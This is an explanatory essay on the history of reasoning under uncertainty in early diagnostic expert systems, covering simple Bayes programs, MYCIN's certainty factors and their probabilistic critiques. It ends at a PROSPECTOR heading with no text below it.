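# Dependencies among hypotheses: from rule-based expert systems to Bayesian networks

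## What a diagnostic program had to compute, and why full probability looked impossible

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a narrow field using knowledge taken from human experts. Two of the best-known early ones, both from the 1970s, are MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections, and PROSPECTOR, which helped geologists look for ore. Both did a kind of diagnosis, in which they had to judge which of several possible states of the world had produced a set of observations. Each possible state, such as a disease, a machine fault or a copper deposit, is called a hypothesis. An observation that bears on a hypothesis is called evidence or, in medicine, a finding.

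A single finding rarely confirms or rules out a diagnosis. Fever accompanies many diseases, and some patients with appendicitis have no fever. A diagnostic program therefore needs a number for how far each finding should shift belief in each hypothesis, and a method for combining these numbers when a patient has several findings.

Combining evidence is difficult because diseases can exclude one another or compete to explain the same symptom, and two findings can be the same fact recorded twice. MYCIN, which used numbers called certainty factors, and PROSPECTOR mostly ignored such dependencies and adjusted belief in each hypothesis separately. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with probabilities attached that show which variables depend directly on which, later included them. The builders of the first systems knew that probability theory had an exact answer. According to Henrion, Breese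 and Horvitz (1991), in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, they intended their own schemes as approximations to an ideal they thought unattainable.

### Bayes' theorem and the likelihood ratio

The exact answer begins with a prior, the probability of a hypothesis *h* before anyone takes the evidence into account. Its probability afterwards is the posterior, P(h | e), read "the probability of h given e". Bayes' theorem connects the two:

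P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Bayes' theorem is useful in medicine because doctors want the probability of a disease given a symptom, and the theorem calculates it using the probability of the symptom given the disease. The latter is steadier because it reflects how the disease works, while the probability doctors want changes with how common the disease and its rivals are. Heckerman writes in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that expert physicians also prefer to estimate the probability of the symptom given the disease.

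A second form of the theorem is easier to use by hand. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1. Writing the theorem once for *h* and once for "not h", and dividing, removes P(e) and leaves:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio, P(e | h) / P(e | not h), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of the hypothesis unchanged, a ratio of 10 multiplies them by ten, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

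A small worked case comes from the physician Homer Warner, whose group wrote one of the first diagnostic programs. Warner, Toronto and colleagues (1961), in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*, imagined a population in which every patient has one of two diseases, here A and B, and may show any of three symptoms:

| | Share of patients | Symptom 1 | Symptom 2 | Symptom 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
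| Disease A | 0.23 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Disease B | 0.77 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A patient arrives with symptoms 1 and 3 and without symptom 2. The prior odds on A are 0.23/0.77, or about 0.30. Symptom 1 has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The absence of symptom 2 is also evidence, with a ratio of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Symptom 3 slightly favours A, with a ratio of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Multiplying the prior odds by the three ratios gives posterior odds of 0.0168, or a probability of 0.0165 for A and 0.9835 for B.

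The multiplication is valid only if the symptoms are conditionally independent given the disease. Two things are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one does not change the probability of the other. Among patients with disease B, those who have symptom 1 must be exactly as likely as the rest to have symptom 2, and the same must hold among patients with disease A.

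This assumption still allows symptoms to be related across the whole population. In the example, 31.5% of all patients have symptom 2, but only about 22% of those with symptom 1 do, because most patients with symptom 1 have disease B, in which symptom 2 is rare. Warner and colleagues accepted associations of this kind, which arise only because diseases differ in their symptoms, but ruled out a direct causal link between one symptom and another.

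Some writers also assumed that findings are independent in the population at large, as well as within a disease. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that this fails badly. Under both assumptions, P(h | e₁) × P(h | e₂) must equal P(h | e₁ and e₂) × P(h), and since no probability exceeds 1, the left side cannot exceed the prior, P(h). If a disease has a prior of 1/11 and one finding raises its probability to 8/11, any second finding could, on its own, raise the probability to 1/8 at most. Two strong clues to the same uncommon disease would be mathematically impossible, yet doctors see such pairs all the time.

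### The size of the full table

Without any assumptions about independence, a diagnostic program needs a joint table that gives a probability for each possible combination of values for all the diseases and findings. With *n* yes/no variables there are 2ⁿ combinations. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others and the table needs 2ⁿ − 1 separate numbers. That is 1,023 for ten variables and 1,073,741,823 for thirty.

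Henrion and colleagues counted the prior and conditional probabilities separately. Because a patient may have any combination of *n* diseases, the priors require 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. For each combination, *m* findings require another 2ᵐ − 1, or 2ⁿ(2ᵐ − 1) across all combinations. They judged the approach impractical without simplification beyond two or three hypotheses and as many pieces of evidence.

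Warner's program dealt with 33 diagnoses and 50 symptoms. If all 83 were free yes/no variables, a full probability table would need nearly 10²⁵ numbers. Assuming that each patient has only one diagnosis reduces this to about 3.7 × 10¹⁶. For data, Warner and colleagues had 1,035 patients referred to their laboratory, the published literature, and, for the rarest defects, estimates based on physiology. Most cells in any such table would describe a combination of diagnoses and symptoms that nobody had ever seen in a patient.

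Lack of data was a bigger worry than storage. Adams called it the main practical limit on Bayes' theorem, and thought that even with independence assumed, most realistic applications would need an unmanageable number of estimates.

One way round the shortage was to ask experts. Probability theory allows this, since a probability can express a person's degree of belief as well as a frequency, and Henrion and colleagues called it a common misapprehension that probabilistic methods work only with large amounts of data. But no expert could supply a billion judgements, and the judgements experts did supply could be poor. The surgeon Tim de Dombal, whose program helped diagnose abdominal pain, tried replacing figures from patient records with clinicians' estimates. The program's performance fell significantly, according to Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (1999), and de Dombal's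 group went on collecting cases.

### Three kinds of dependency

Most of the numbers in the full table are unnecessary because most variables have little to do with one another. A program's designer needs to know which dependencies are real and how leaving them out affects a diagnosis. Three kinds of dependency recur throughout the history of these systems.

Hypotheses may exclude one another. For example, an unidentified aircraft can be of only one type. If the list of types is complete, their probabilities must add up to 1, so whatever raises one of them lowers the total of the rest. Hypotheses are called mutually exclusive and exhaustive when exactly one of them is true.

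Hypotheses can also be alternative explanations for the same finding without excluding each other. Henrion and colleagues give the example of someone who is sneezing and may have a cold, an allergy, or both. Before the sneezing starts, learning about the allergy doesn't change the probability of a cold. Once it has started, seeing a cat makes an allergy attack more likely and a cold less likely, because an allergy would be enough to explain the sneezing. This is usually called explaining away.

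Heckerman gives a similar example of a car that will not start. The battery may be dead or the tank empty. If the driver then finds that the radio is dead too, a dead battery becomes more likely and an empty tank less likely, although the radio has no connection with fuel. A program that kept a separate tally for "tank empty" would have no obvious way to count the dead radio as evidence, and the radio would be relevant to the tank only because the car had failed to start.

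The remaining kind concerns the evidence. One finding may repeat part of what another already conveyed. Heckerman's example is the news after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, when radio, television and newspapers might all carry the claim that thousands had died. If all three reports came from a single source, they are weaker evidence than three independent reports would be.

An invented example shows the size of the error. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 50 and each of three reports, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 5. Multiplying the prior odds by all three ratios gives odds of 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%. If the second and third reports copy the first, the correct odds are 1 to 10, or 9%.

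### Programs that used simple Bayes

The first workable compromise predates the term "expert system". In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed treating medical diagnosis as a problem in conditional probability. The model that followed from their proposal, now called simple Bayes, assumes that exactly one of the hypotheses is true and that the findings are conditionally independent given that hypothesis.

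Together, these assumptions reduce the numbers needed to *m* × *n* conditional probabilities and *n* − 1 priors. For 33 diagnoses and 50 symptoms, that is only 1,682 numbers.

Warner and colleagues chose congenital heart disease for their diagnostic program because doctors could check the diagnosis afterwards by passing a catheter into the heart or by operating. A physician ticked symptoms on a list, an operator punched them onto a card, and the computer printed every disease with a probability above 1%. The 33 possible diagnoses included "normal" because a tenth of the patients sent to the laboratory had nothing wrong with their hearts.

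Clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips, occurs in the same heart patients as severe cyanosis, a blue tinge from lack of oxygen, so they made clubbing part of the definition of severe cyanosis instead of listing it separately. They warned that redundant symptoms would inflate the probability of diseases in which those symptoms are common. In the two-disease example, if a fourth symptom always accompanied symptom 1 and the program counted both, the odds on A would be multiplied by another 0.125. A's probability would drop from about 1 in 60 to about 1 in 480, even though the fourth symptom added no information.

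A single finding could also change the probability of a diagnosis considerably. For one patient, the program gave a probability of 0.83 to isolated pulmonary stenosis, a narrowing at the outlet from the heart to the lungs, and surgery confirmed the diagnosis. The probability would have been 0.97 if the patient had not complained of breathlessness when lying down.

Over 36 cases, the program's leading diagnosis was right at least as often as those of three experienced cardiologists working from the same information. This is encouraging, though 36 cases spread over 33 diagnoses are too few to show much about its accuracy on any one diagnosis. The cases tested both the program's table of numbers and its assumption that symptoms are conditionally independent in patients with the same diagnosis. Warner and colleagues argued that any test of the program tested only the table, because their equation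 followed directly from the definition of conditional probability. But the equation multiplies the symptom probabilities together, and that step depends on the independence assumption, which the definition does not supply.

De Dombal's program, at the General Infirmary in Leeds, received a far more thorough trial. Between January and December 1971, his group followed 304 emergency patients whose abdominal pain had begun within the past week. The program chose among seven diagnoses, including appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation and "non-specific abdominal pain", the label for pain with no apparent cause. Its probabilities came from the records of real patients. The researchers entered what the registrar, a middle-ranking hospital doctor, had found on first seeing the patient, and withheld the output from the clinical team so that it could not influence treatment. They judged the program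 against the final diagnosis, which was usually made at operation.

| Who made the diagnosis | Share correct |
|---|---|
| House surgeons, the most junior doctors (266 patients) | 72.2% |
| Registrars | 77.0% |
| Most senior clinician to see each patient | 79.6% |
| Program | 91.8% |

The program gave a wrong diagnosis or none in 25 cases, and the senior clinicians did so in 62. The program identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. It mistook six patients with non-specific pain for appendicitis cases, an error that can lead to needless surgery, while the senior clinicians mistook 27. If anything, the comparison favoured the senior clinicians, because they often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer.

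The program did well despite its crude assumptions partly because of the choice of problem. Only eight of the 304 patients had a condition outside the seven categories, so the assumption that exactly one listed hypothesis was true was nearly correct. The program failed on all eight because it could only choose among the seven. The group had also checked which items different clinicians recorded in the same way, and dropped those on which they disagreed. The trial is good evidence that simple Bayes can work in a narrow field with carefully defined findings. It did not compare the program with one that modelled overlapping symptoms, so it doesn't show how much the second assumption reduced its accuracy.

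The program's success partly carried over to other hospitals. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared a period with the program to a period before it, covering eight centres, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. Hasman reports that diagnostic accuracy rose from 45% to 65% and the rate of operations that found nothing fell by half. Some of the improvement may have come from the structured form on which doctors recorded their findings, since they seemed to do better merely by filling it in.

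Moving the program also showed that it depended on local conditions. Hospitals with different referral habits had different priors, and doctors elsewhere used the same words for different signs. Attempts to extend the program to other conditions, such as gynaecological disorders, failed. A consultation took about five minutes, which was too long for a doctor seeing 15 to 20 patients a day, so few doctors used it routinely.

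### The complaints

Enthusiasm for simple Bayes had begun to fade by the early 1970s. Henrion and colleagues attribute this partly to awkward programs that fitted badly into a doctor's working day. People more often blamed the method's two assumptions, and critics began calling it "Idiot's Bayes".

One complaint about simple Bayes was that it assumes the patient has only one disease. *A diagnostic method that uses causal knowledge and linear programming in the application of Bayes' formula* points out that this assumption fails most often in complicated cases, where several diseases are likely at once and a physician is most likely to want a second opinion. The assumption also makes simple Bayes handle explaining away incorrectly. Simple Bayes lowers the probability of a cold when evidence for an allergy comes in, but it would do so even if the patient had not sneezed, because it treats every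 pair of diseases as incompatible and so can never conclude that the patient has both.

The same paper calls the assumption of conditional independence "particularly questionable" because it may give acceptable accuracy in some fields but not in others, so nobody can rely on it across all of medicine. In *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, Gammerman and Thatcher later returned to acute abdominal pain and used hospital records to estimate the probabilities of nine diagnostic groups without that assumption. This approach required records that most fields did not have.

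Critics in artificial intelligence also objected that a table of conditional probabilities looked nothing like the way an expert reasons. A doctor could not easily put her knowledge into it or get an explanation from it that she would trust. Many of these critics came to believe that any use of Bayes' theorem required the two assumptions. Henrion and colleagues rightly call this a misconception, since the theorem holds for any joint distribution. But all the working programs people had seen made those assumptions, and the only alternative on offer was a table with billions of entries.

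## MYCIN: rules with certainty factors

MYCIN was an attempt to put a specialist's knowledge into a program without the tables of conditional probabilities that critics of simple Bayes disliked. Edward Shortliffe developed it at Stanford in the 1970s for his doctorate, with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and physicians who treated infections. It recommended antibiotics for patients with bacteria in the blood and, later, for patients with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. These patients often need treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to infer the likely organisms from partial evidence.

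### How a consultation worked

MYCIN's knowledge was stored as rules, about 200 in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, by van Melle (1978), one of the program's developers, gives a typical rule: if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic, then there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor (CF), a number from −1 to 1 that represents how much the evidence changes belief in the hypothesis.

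MYCIN worked backwards from a question, a method known as backward chaining. To identify an organism, it fetched every rule that drew a conclusion about identity. The *Bacteroides* rule depended on whether the organism was anaerobic. If that was still unknown, MYCIN made it a new goal and fetched the rules that could settle it. The program asked the doctor only when its rules could not supply the answer, and if the doctor didn't know either, it skipped the rule that needed it.

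Van Melle describes a consultation about a 55-year-old man with a Gram-negative rod in his blood. The doctor thought the infection had entered through the gut, and could type a 6 after that answer to show a certainty of 6 out of 10. After about fifty questions, MYCIN listed four organisms that might be responsible and recommended gentamicin, a single drug that acts against all four.

### The arithmetic

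Shortliffe and Buchanan published the scheme in 1975, in *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine*. They defined two quantities. The measure of belief, MB, applies when evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis, and is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. The measure of disbelief, MD, applies when evidence lowers the probability, and is the share of the existing belief that it removes:

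MB = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

MD = (P(h) − P(h | e)) / P(h)

CF = MB − MD

Evidence that raises a probability from 0.10 to 0.64 has a certainty factor of 0.6, because it raises the probability by 0.54 out of a possible 0.90. Evidence that lowers the same probability to 0.04 has a factor of −0.6, because it lowers it by 0.06 out of a possible 0.10. In practice, the experts rarely worked from probabilities and instead read a rule and said how strong it seemed.

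MYCIN then needed formulas for putting the rules together:

| Situation | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules support the same hypothesis (parallel combination) | x + y − xy | 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.76 |
| Two rules count against the same hypothesis | x + y + xy | −0.6 and −0.4 give −0.76 |
| One rule's conclusion is the next rule's premise (serial combination) | xy, or 0 if the premise has a negative CF | 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.40 |
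| A premise joins conditions with AND | the lowest CF | 0.7 and 0.9 give 0.7 |
| A premise joins conditions with OR | the highest CF | 0.7 and 0.9 give 0.9 |

Heckerman applies several of these in a small example about chest pain. One rule, with a factor of 0.9, concludes "heart attack" from chest pain and shortness of breath. Nobody has asked the patient about either symptom, but a grimace suggests chest pain (0.7) and a hand at the throat suggests shortness of breath (0.9). The AND formula takes the lower number, 0.7, and serial combination multiplies it by the rule's factor, 0.9, to give 0.63 for heart attack.

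MYCIN also used a cutoff in most of its rules, treating a condition with a certainty factor of 0.2 or less as not known. This stopped the program from asking a string of questions about a weakly supported possibility. A chain of three rules with factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 yields 0.196, so those rules could not build on its conclusion.

Writing the same evidence as one rule or several could change the resulting certainty factor. Suppose that A, B and C are each evidence for D with a factor of 0.5, and a patient has all three. Three separate rules produce a total of 0.875, while a single rule with "A or B or C" as its premise produces 0.5. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, acknowledged the discrepancy and doubted that it would matter much in practice. But writing three rules implies that A, B and C are separate reasons to believe D, while writing one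 implies that they are three signs of the same thing. A rule writer who split the single rule into three was therefore making an assumption about dependency, perhaps without noticing.

Small certainty factors also add up quickly. Ten rules with a factor of 0.3 each bring the total to 0.97, which is misleading if several of them rest on the same underlying fact, because that fact is counted more than once.

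### The 1977 change

Until about 1977 MYCIN kept separate totals of belief and disbelief for each hypothesis and subtracted one from the other at the end. A single contrary finding could therefore cancel any amount of support. Buchanan and Shortliffe describe a case in which eight or nine supporting rules, with factors between 0.4 and 0.8, bring the total belief to 0.999. If one opposing rule with a factor of −0.8 then applies, the result is 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199, just below the cutoff.

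Van Melle replaced the subtraction with a new formula for a positive and a negative factor:

CF = (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of |x| and |y|)

With the new formula, the same case gives 0.199/0.2, or 0.995. When the evidence for and against a hypothesis is nearly equal, the change is small in absolute terms. For example, 0.55 against −0.5 gives 0.1 instead of 0.05. The new formula also let the program store one number per hypothesis instead of two.

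This was an improvement if the nine supporting rules were independent. But if they largely repeated one another, 0.999 was too high, and the new formula made it harder for contrary evidence to lower it.

### Why the builders set probability aside

Shortliffe and Buchanan originally intended to use probabilities and Bayes' theorem. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who sat on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed them to tie their numbers to probability theory. He also asked whether they were modelling how physicians think or how they ought to think. They replied that they wanted a program that reached good decisions and that practising doctors could follow, not a model of either kind.

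One obstacle was a lack of data. De Dombal's program had records that supplied frequencies for seven kinds of abdominal pain, but most of MYCIN's rules had no equivalent source. A few certainty factors, such as those linking a patient's age to the cause of meningitis, came from published studies, and the rest were judgements. Buchanan and Shortliffe remark that where rule writers could be more precise, they would usually have had a prior and a posterior probability and would not have needed a single-number scheme.

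Doctors were also more comfortable with the scheme. According to Adams, most were not used to thinking in probability ratios, but would readily say whether a finding counted for or against a disease and rate the strength of that evidence out of ten.

The builders also wanted to add knowledge one rule at a time. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, explains that they deliberately did not link the rules in a fixed network, so that the knowledge would stay "modular and manipulable". An expert could correct or add a rule without reworking the others. As a result, a rule's certainty factor refers only to the hypothesis and the finding, although how much a finding should change belief generally also depends on what else is already known.

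MYCIN also left out prior probabilities. Buchanan and Shortliffe defended this by pointing out that when many hypotheses compete and nothing is yet known, each one's prior is small, so a certainty factor is almost the same as a posterior probability. For example, evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.01 to 0.60 has a certainty factor of 0.596. This defence is reasonable for the identity of an organism, but MYCIN used the same arithmetic for yes/no questions, where the defence fails because one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 0.5.

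Some certainty factors reflected importance as well as belief. *Pseudomonas* is one of several organisms that can infect a burn, but it often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so the experts gave it extra weight to make sure the program considered it when choosing drugs. That may be sensible medicine, but it means nobody could check such a number against how often burned patients have *Pseudomonas*.

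### What they advised about related evidence

In his thesis, Shortliffe told rule writers how to handle dependencies. They were to group dependent pieces of evidence in a single rule, so that an expert could judge the combination as a whole, and to check each new rule for bad interactions with existing ones. When hypotheses were mutually exclusive, the certainty factors that a single observation gave them were to total no more than 1.

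The last instruction follows from the original definition. A positive certainty factor cannot exceed the posterior probability, and the posteriors of mutually exclusive hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1. Shortliffe noted in an internal memo that the project often broke this rule. In one printed consultation, MYCIN gave an organism's identity as *E. coli* (0.74), *Bacteroides* (0.7), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.4) and several others with lower scores. The first two alone add up to 1.44, although the program's design classed identity as a question with only one true answer.

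The January 1976 memo set out five alternatives to the existing model. Shortliffe favoured looking closely at one that would have added prior probabilities. The group never built it, partly for lack of time but mostly because MYCIN was already making excellent decisions. Some members also preferred to ask experts for one number per rule instead of two or more.

### The messages of 1976

A few weeks later the problem came up again in practice. Victor Yu, a physician, was writing the rules for meningitis, and many of his clues were weak bedside observations. He gave them certainty factors such as 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, expecting several together to pass the cutoff of 0.2. Buchanan and Shortliffe reprint the electronic messages that followed.

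Bill Clancey, then a student on the project, was unhappy with Yu's rules because a clue worth 0.1 might combine well with one clue and make no sense with another. He did not expect Yu or anyone else to give a fact "a weighting that is independent of the entire context". He imagined a patient who met six conditions at once but who, with her illness, should never have received corticosteroids. A doctor would stop and ask why someone had prescribed them, while the program would keep adding up evidence for a fungal infection. Clancey suspected that Yu's rules worked only as a group and should have been a single rule.

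Yu answered that he had separated the conditions because he believed they were independent, and because separate rules would cover subtle clinical situations that nobody would otherwise have written down. Another member of the group, Jan Aikins, worried that a doctor in Boston could not add a meningitis rule without upsetting the system, and that infectious-disease experts elsewhere would dispute the numbers. Yu thought that precise criteria helped with both problems. They gave the doctor in Boston something to follow, and if another physician had data against one of Yu's numbers, he wanted to hear about it, since patients' lives depended on the program. Buchanan admitted that he was generally uneasy about the certainty factor model, "which we all know needs improving".

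By 1 March Clancey had concluded that the problem affected every rule in the system and that Yu's small numbers were not its real cause. In a memo two days later he worked through an example about whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain has a certainty factor of 0.1 for rain, many clouds 0.1, and summer −0.9. Each number seemed right to him on its own. For a cloudy summer day with that forecast, the formula then in use gave 0.19 − 0.9 = −0.71, a strong expectation of dry weather. Clancey's own judgement was 0.5 in favour of rain, because clouds and a forecast of rain are unusual in summer and so mean more when they occur. The formula adopted in 1977 would have done worse on this example, giving −0.88.

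The memo also says that to be sure rules are modular, one would have to check every combination of rules that could apply together. For each combination, the formula has to give the factor that the expert would give to a single rule with all their conditions. Ten rules about the same hypothesis have 1,013 combinations of two or more. The expert would have to consider each of them, and separate rules were meant to avoid this explosion of judgements.

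Clancey added that none of this was new. Shortliffe's thesis already contained the condition for combining rules safely, but Clancey suspected that most of the group had failed to appreciate it. MYCIN's builders knew about the dependencies but left rule writers to deal with them, and the program's arithmetic did not enforce the condition.

### Adams's critique

Adams published his analysis the same year, showing that much of the supposed alternative to probability was ordinary probability with strong assumptions. By the definition of MB, 1 − MB is the share of doubt that remains after the evidence. If two findings are independent, both in the whole population and among patients without the disease, the remaining shares multiply. For example, MBs of 0.6 and 0.4 leave 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 of the doubt, so the combined MB is 0.76. Multiplying the shares in this way gives MYCIN's parallel formula,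 and a similar argument gives the formula for disbelief.

Experts who accept these assumptions cannot choose their numbers freely. In the earlier example of a disease with a prior of 1/11, the first finding has a measure of belief of 0.7. If findings are also independent among patients with the disease, the second can have a measure of at most 0.0375, which Adams prints as 0.035. An expert who gave the second finding 0.5, an ordinary number in MYCIN's rules, would contradict the assumptions behind the formula, because they would then make the probability of the disease after both findings 4.4, which exceeds 1.

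Ranking was another problem, because MYCIN used certainty factors to decide which organisms deserved treatment. Adams compared two hypotheses:

| | Prior | Posterior | Certainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The first hypothesis is more probable both before and after the evidence, but it ranks lower because the certainty factor measures the change in belief, and the second hypothesis started with a lower probability. Equal priors would remove the problem.

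He also objected to the scheme's formulas for joint hypotheses, which likewise take the lower factor for "both" and the higher for "either". If two diseases exclude one another, the chance that a patient has both is zero, but the formula gives "both" the lower factor. The chance of having one or the other should be greater than the chance of either disease alone, but the formula gives "either" only the higher factor.

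Buchanan and Shortliffe accepted much of this. They included Adams's paper in their 1984 book and conceded that if MYCIN had needed to name a single best diagnosis, its choice would have been open to doubt.

### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), David Heckerman, also at Stanford, began by showing that the original definition of certainty factors conflicts with one of the MYCIN builders' requirements, that the order of the evidence should not matter. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.4, and one finding has a certainty factor of 0.7 and another has a factor of −0.5. Applying the definition to the positive finding first raises the probability to 0.82, and the negative finding then lowers it to 0.41. In the reverse order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

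He therefore dropped the definition and kept the requirements. Evidence should combine in any order, a factor of 0 should change nothing, equal and opposite factors should cancel, and a rule's effect should not depend on what else is known. He then proved that any probabilistic quantity meeting these conditions must be a function of the likelihood ratio. Infinitely many functions qualify, and one of them reproduces MYCIN's parallel formula exactly. With L for the likelihood ratio:

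CF = (L − 1) / L, when L is at least 1

CF = L − 1, when L is less than 1

Factors of 0.6 and 0.4 correspond to likelihood ratios of 2.5 and 1.67. Multiplying them gives 4.17, which converts back to 0.76. The same method works for the case that prompted the 1977 change. Factors of 0.999 and −0.8 correspond to ratios of 1,000 and 0.2, and their product, 200, converts to 0.995. Van Melle made the change for practical reasons, but it also made the program consistent with Bayes' theorem. In the example with a prior of 0.4, the posterior is now 0.53 whichever finding comes first.

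This reading removes the restriction that Adams found, because it doesn't require findings to be independent across the whole population. For parallel combination, it still requires them to be independent both given that the hypothesis is true and given that it is false. Simple Bayes needs only the first condition, for each of its hypotheses. The second is harder to meet because the cases where a hypothesis is false are a mixture of cases from all the other hypotheses, and findings are usually dependent within a mixture even if they are independent under each hypothesis in it. Heckerman, in his later survey, therefore judged MYCIN's assumptions stronger than those of simple Bayes, the method whose unrealistic assumptions certainty factors were meant to avoid. With three or more mutually exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses, MYCIN's assumptions are essentially impossible to satisfy, a result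 that became important in the analysis of PROSPECTOR.

Serial combination assumes that the two ends of a chain are independent once the middle step is known to be true or known to be false. MYCIN's version also discards information. In Heckerman's example, liking solo backpacking trips is evidence against being an extrovert (−0.5), and being an extrovert is evidence for doing some kind of social work (0.4). MYCIN draws no conclusion about social work from the backpacking, because its rule applies only to extroverts. If not being an extrovert is evidence against doing social work (−0.4), the change in belief should be −0.2. In 1985 Heckerman held that MYCIN's serial formula could have no probabilistic interpretation, but he later called it a close approximation to the axioms of probability.

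Heckerman's reinterpretation also raised doubts about what the experts had meant. The project had asked them vague questions, such as how strongly a finding confirmed a hypothesis, and Heckerman thought their answers were closer to posterior probabilities than to changes in belief. For a disease with a prior of 1/11, a certainty factor of 0.7 gives a posterior of 0.73 under the original definition but 0.25 under Heckerman's.

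Shortliffe later accepted the criticism. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, sets out the model's limits and recommends Bayesian networks as a better-founded replacement.

### How good was the advice?

Despite all this, MYCIN gave good advice. The best evidence comes from a blinded trial by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who did not know how the program worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infection. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student) prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had received was included as a tenth set of prescriptions.

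Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged every prescription. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge considered it either equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
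|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest score, while the five faculty members averaged 55.5%. It led the best of them by two ratings out of 80, which is too small a margin to conclude that it was better than the specialists, but it clearly performed at their level. The hospital's own doctors had also covered every treatable organism, though often by giving two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of the judges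 wanted a different or broader treatment.

Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases are few, but reported that tests on several hundred other cases confirmed the program's competence. The bigger limitation for the argument about dependencies is that the judges rated prescriptions without seeing the certainty factors. A program with badly distorted certainty factors could therefore score well if the distortions didn't change its choice of drug.

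### Why the errors rarely showed

Clancey and a colleague, Greg Cooper, tested how much the numbers mattered. In 1979 they ran the same ten cases again after rounding the factors on all the rules to coarser and coarser scales. Buchanan and Shortliffe report the results:

| Values allowed for a positive factor | Same organisms | Different organisms | Different organisms and different treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
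| 0, 0.1, 0.2 … 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4 … 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The cases in the last column are also counted in the column before it, so the first two figures in each row add up to ten. On the coarsest scale, a rule's strength could only be "no effect", "half" or "certain". With this scale, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine of the ten cases, but the treatment stayed the same in seven of the ten.

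Part of the explanation lies in how MYCIN used its rules. The chains of rules were short, and a premise often reached the next rule with a certainty factor of 1, so serial combination could introduce little distortion. Many conclusions depended on a single rule, so MYCIN used the parallel formula, with its demanding assumptions, for only a few key questions, such as the identity of the organism.

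The rest of the explanation is medical. MYCIN sorted the organisms by certainty factor, cut the list at the largest gap and looked for drugs that would cover everything above it. In the consultation that ended with gentamicin, the prescription would have been the same if the four suspected organisms had been ranked in a different order or given factors that were much too high. MYCIN handled rival organisms as if they could all be present, but that wouldn't have mattered, because treating for all of them was the right response to not knowing which one was there.

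In the sensitivity test, Clancey and Cooper changed only the strengths of the rules and still combined them with the usual formula, so they did not measure how much the independence assumptions hurt performance. Heckerman took the result as a hint that MYCIN's performance might not depend on a careful treatment of uncertainty. If so, the 1979 trial is good evidence for the knowledge in the rules but little evidence for certainty factors.

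Adams had already given a similar explanation for MYCIN's success, and warned that the same model could not do as well in many other fields. Other groups soon tried it in other fields, and certainty factors became the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based programs. The Stanford project turned MYCIN's machinery into EMYCIN, a general tool for building expert systems. A researcher applying certainty factors to a different system, HASP/SIAP, pointed out to the MYCIN group how quickly many pieces of weak evidence added up to near certainty.

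## PROSPECTOR: likelihood ratios and the limits of independent updating

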